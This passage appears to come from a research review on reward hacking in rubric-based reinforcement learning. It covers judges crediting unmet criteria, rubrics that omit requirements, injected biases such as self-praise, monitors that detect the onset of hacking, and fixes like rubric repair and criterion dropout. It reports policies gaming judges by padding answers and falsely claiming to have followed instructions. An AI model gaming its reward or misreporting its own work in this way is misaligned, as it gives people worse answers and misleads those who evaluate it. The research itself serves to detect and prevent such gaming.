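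A stable reward can measure the wrong thing for two reasons. The judge may credit a response for a criterion it does not meet, or the response may meet the criteria but lack something the rubric omits. A judge that applies the rubric more accurately helps only with the first problem.

### Credit for criteria that were not met

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts. One run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used for training, and another used a strong judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, not used in training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's scores comes from the judge.

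To track the gap, the researchers looked at criteria that had just begun to earn credit. Let $N = 1$ if the training judge credits a criterion at one checkpoint but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and let $J = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. If $w$ is the criterion's weight, then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

For example, if the policy gains credit on criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

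| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and leveled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

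The exploitation rate can also rise simply because a policy has stopped improving, since many newly credited criteria may then be borderline ones that the judge accepts at one checkpoint and rejects at the next. The 65% is therefore not the share of all credit that is undeserved. The decline on HealthBench is more direct evidence that the policy got worse.

GPT-5.4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 53,447 undeserved credits, and the researchers sorted these into three groups. The examples below adapt the rubric for finding a stone in the ureter.

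| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Response that the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Explains that CT detects stones of different sizes and compositions | Mentions only sizes |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Names non-contrast CT as the most sensitive scan | Recommends the scan without saying how sensitive it is |
| Matches the topic too loosely | 29.4% | Names non-contrast CT as the most sensitive scan | Says that "imaging" is very sensitive |

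GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge's credit depends on the response containing the required content. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit.

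In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training, deleting everything that met the criterion in question. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively, so the required content made some difference, but far less than it should have. Some of the original credit may already have been undeserved, leaving nothing relevant to delete, so the test does not show that 82% of all credit is undeserved.

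Few developers can afford to have three frontier models grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample ten responses, and measure how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If training has taught the policy to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, $\Delta$ is close to zero. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving midway through training even though the reward was still rising. Because $\Delta$ measures progress towards the policy's own interpretation of the rubric, it cannot detect anything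 the rubric omits.

### Requirements missing from the rubric

The strong judge did not prevent the other failure. For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained policy's responses with those of the original model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their overall quality fell by 1.02 points. Quality fell less with a stronger judge. Across the four runs, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science.

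The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to meeting 42.5%, while its performance on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became longer and made more false claims. A rubric that lists the facts an answer should include cannot also list every false or irrelevant thing the answer might add.

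This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a policy with the weights rebalanced. The comparison also used model judges rather than people, but such judges often favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is more convincing.

A rising score on HealthBench, a common benchmark, can hide the same failure as a rising reward. The policy that lost these comparisons was still improving on HealthBench, where 76% of the weight also goes to criteria that reward including content.

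### Hacking with a known cause

In ordinary training, many biases act at once and nobody knows when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding one bias on purpose:

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded both parts to see when the policy began optimizing for the bonus. They defined the onset of hacking as the step when the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both passed set thresholds.

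They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of prompts with detailed instructions). Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Dataset | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
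| A fixed format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it, measured over the first 60 steps. Self-praise appeared mostly in unsuccessful responses at first, so the clean score discouraged it. Features that were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones spread sooner. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but they show that a judge's bias can have little visible effect for hundreds of steps. Good early training is therefore weak evidence that the judge is safe to train against. Self-praise is also a realistic case, since Liu and Wang's policy learned to claim that it had followed its instructions.

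Hacking damaged the skill each run was meant to teach. After training on VerInstruct, the policy scored 33.3 on IFBench without a bonus and between 23.7 and 27.3 with one. Arena-Hard scores barely changed, and the self-praising policy scored slightly higher than the one trained without a bonus (10.5 compared with 8.5). So a score from another model is a poor check if that model has the same bias.

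Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking by comparing early and late responses. The agent had access to the combined score but not its two parts. Its best version's estimates were off from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps, while monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it does not measure false alarms.

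### Separating excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward does most harm when it misranks the best responses. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$ has the ideal solution

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy pursue the reward harder. Suppose the rewards of the original model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of those responses ends up with 63% of the trained policy's probability, and the bottom tenth with less than 0.01%.

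When $\beta$ is 0.01, a correct reward gives the trained policy a 99% win rate against the original model. The win rate falls to 91% if the reward reverses the order of the top tenth of responses, and to 51% if it reverses the top half. Reversing the bottom tenth makes almost no difference.

This analysis assumes that two equally good responses always get the same reward. It does not cover a judge that favors longer responses whatever their quality, which is a common form of reward hacking.

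The method that follows from the argument refines a rubric in rounds:

1. Strong models write a pool of responses to the prompt.
2. A judge scores the pool with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds or rewrites criteria to capture what distinguishes them.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring a response to say the patient needs urgent imaging. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on medical prompts.

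| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. They also remained poor at the task they were designed for, comparing strong responses. Refinement raised accuracy on these pairs from 40.3% to at most 49.2%, counting ties as errors.

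GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gains are more independent of those preferences. Only 6.6% of the refinements introduced penalties, so the method may do little about rubrics that mostly reward adding content.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a rubric's weaknesses by having an attacker model write a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw. If a separate quality check confirms the flaw, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria remain. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

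In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location. A policy could still add another false claim, so adding checks this way works best when the likely errors are few and predictable.

On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for Chasing the Tail and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out an actual flawed response. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain did not come from adding many more criteria.

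A reward model's accuracy on pairs may not predict how well it trains a policy, since the most accurate reward model in EvoLM's comparison trained the worst policy. But RubricArmor also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after GRPO training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chasing the Tail had a slightly higher ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% compared with 39.6%), while RubricArmor led after correction for length (33.6% compared with 31.9%). This suggests that less of RubricArmor's gain came from longer answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of reduced hacking. Tracking a stronger judge's scores throughout training, or testing the repaired rubrics against an independent attacker like the one in ImpossibleRubrics, would give more direct evidence.

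### Revising rubrics from the policy's errors

MetaRubric, which Fan and Yoon built to prevent empty credit, changes both the judging and the rubric. The judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit, so a generous satisfaction score can't make up for a missing location question. The total also shrinks by up to half if the response is irrelevant, incoherent or padded.

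After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision must keep the original requirement and agree better with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses. This guards against drift, but it also prevents revisions from adding requirements that the original rubric missed.

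MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. But Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, came within two points of MetaRubric on both benchmarks for all three policies, and beat it once. A simpler change may therefore achieve much of the improvement over GRPO, though each configuration had only one run.

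A new policy trained on MetaRubric's final rubric scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for GRPO with a fixed judge. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters. A rubric adapted to an advanced policy's remaining errors may be a poor guide for a policy that has just started training.

### Rewarding a random subset of criteria

Rubric Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random share of them at each step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining subset, which has at least three criteria, and draws a new subset at the next step. The judge already grades against the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

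Dropout is meant to stop the policy from relying on an easy way to satisfy one criterion. If "well-organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can earn credit on all of them by opening each response with a bulleted summary. With dropout, the summary earns credit only some of the time.

The table shows Sonnet 4.6's scores for Qwen3-8B, on HealthBench-Hard after medical training and on ResearchQA (research questions) after science training.

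| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak. In both fields, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who cannot tell when the peak has passed.

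Nearly all the results come from single runs, and the one repeated setting gave inconsistent results. With 50% dropout, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger than this variation, but many of the other gains are not.

Dropping single criteria works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria check the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping groups of similarly worded criteria together, which improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from a setting that was run more than once, and in the earlier pair of runs, dropping criteria separately scored 1.1 points higher.

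### When added variation helps

Averaging several verdicts and caching rubrics make the reward more consistent, while dropout makes it less consistent. These methods can be combined because they affect different kinds of variation.

Randomly dropping criteria weakens a lead that rests on one criterion much more than a lead that rests on several. Suppose GRPO compares two responses and gives the better-scoring one an advantage of +1, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. If one response leads only because of its bulleted summary, its lead disappears half the time, and its average advantage falls from 1 to 0.5. If it leads on five separate criteria, the lead disappears only when all five are dropped, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening, so its average advantage is still 0.97.

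This effect depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which restores a reduced lead to full size. Without the division, dropout would halve both leads on average, though it would still make the narrow lead more erratic. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer that greater variability as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

The same arithmetic can be harmful, because a narrow lead may rest on the most important criterion. In the ureter example, naming the right scan is worth 5 points, describing what CT detects is worth 3, and being concise is worth 1. A response that names the right scan but earns nothing else beats one that names the wrong scan but earns the other 4 points. If each criterion is dropped half the time, the correct response's average advantage falls from 1 to 0.125. Under the rule that keeps three criteria, it would fall only to 0.5 in this four-criterion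 rubric. Exempting essential criteria from dropout would avoid the problem, but Yang, Guo and colleagues have not tested this.

| Source of variation | Same for the whole group? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts fluctuate | No | Obscures which response is better |
| Each response gets its own rubric | No | Mixes the rubric's leniency into the ranking |
| A random subset, redrawn at each step | Yes | Makes it harder to rely on one criterion |
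| A random subset, fixed throughout training | Yes | Leaves some requirements out permanently |

Sharing a subset keeps the comparison fair, since a lenient subset raises every score and the effect cancels. Redrawing the subset is just as important. Zhou and colleagues' policy gained less on HealthBench when they permanently removed half the criteria from physicians' rubrics. A redrawn subset still has to cover most of what matters. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7 late in training, slightly below the score without dropout.

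Redrawing also takes time to affect any one prompt. The 600 steps cover the training data about 1.3 times, so training used only one or two subsets for most prompts. Any protection during the first pass must come from criteria that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized".

Dropout can do little to correct a bias that affects every criterion. If the judge gives long responses too much credit throughout the rubric, they will have an advantage under any subset of the criteria. A requirement that the full rubric omits is missing from every subset too.

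Concentrating the reward can be worse than spreading it. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the group's responses differ. The late medical score was 27.0, the lowest of any run, even though this weighting should sharpen the signal. They suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit those criteria.

An unreliable judge already adds plenty of variation to the scores early in training, and dropout can amplify it. Halving the number of equally weighted criteria doubles the variance that independent judging mistakes add to the average score. This matters more for a rubric of seven or eight criteria than for the medical rubrics in these experiments, which average about 30. Since dropout's benefits appeared only after the peak, it may be better to start with the full rubric and drop criteria later. Yang, Guo and colleagues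 mention the opposite schedule, starting with heavy dropout and reducing it to zero, but have tested neither.
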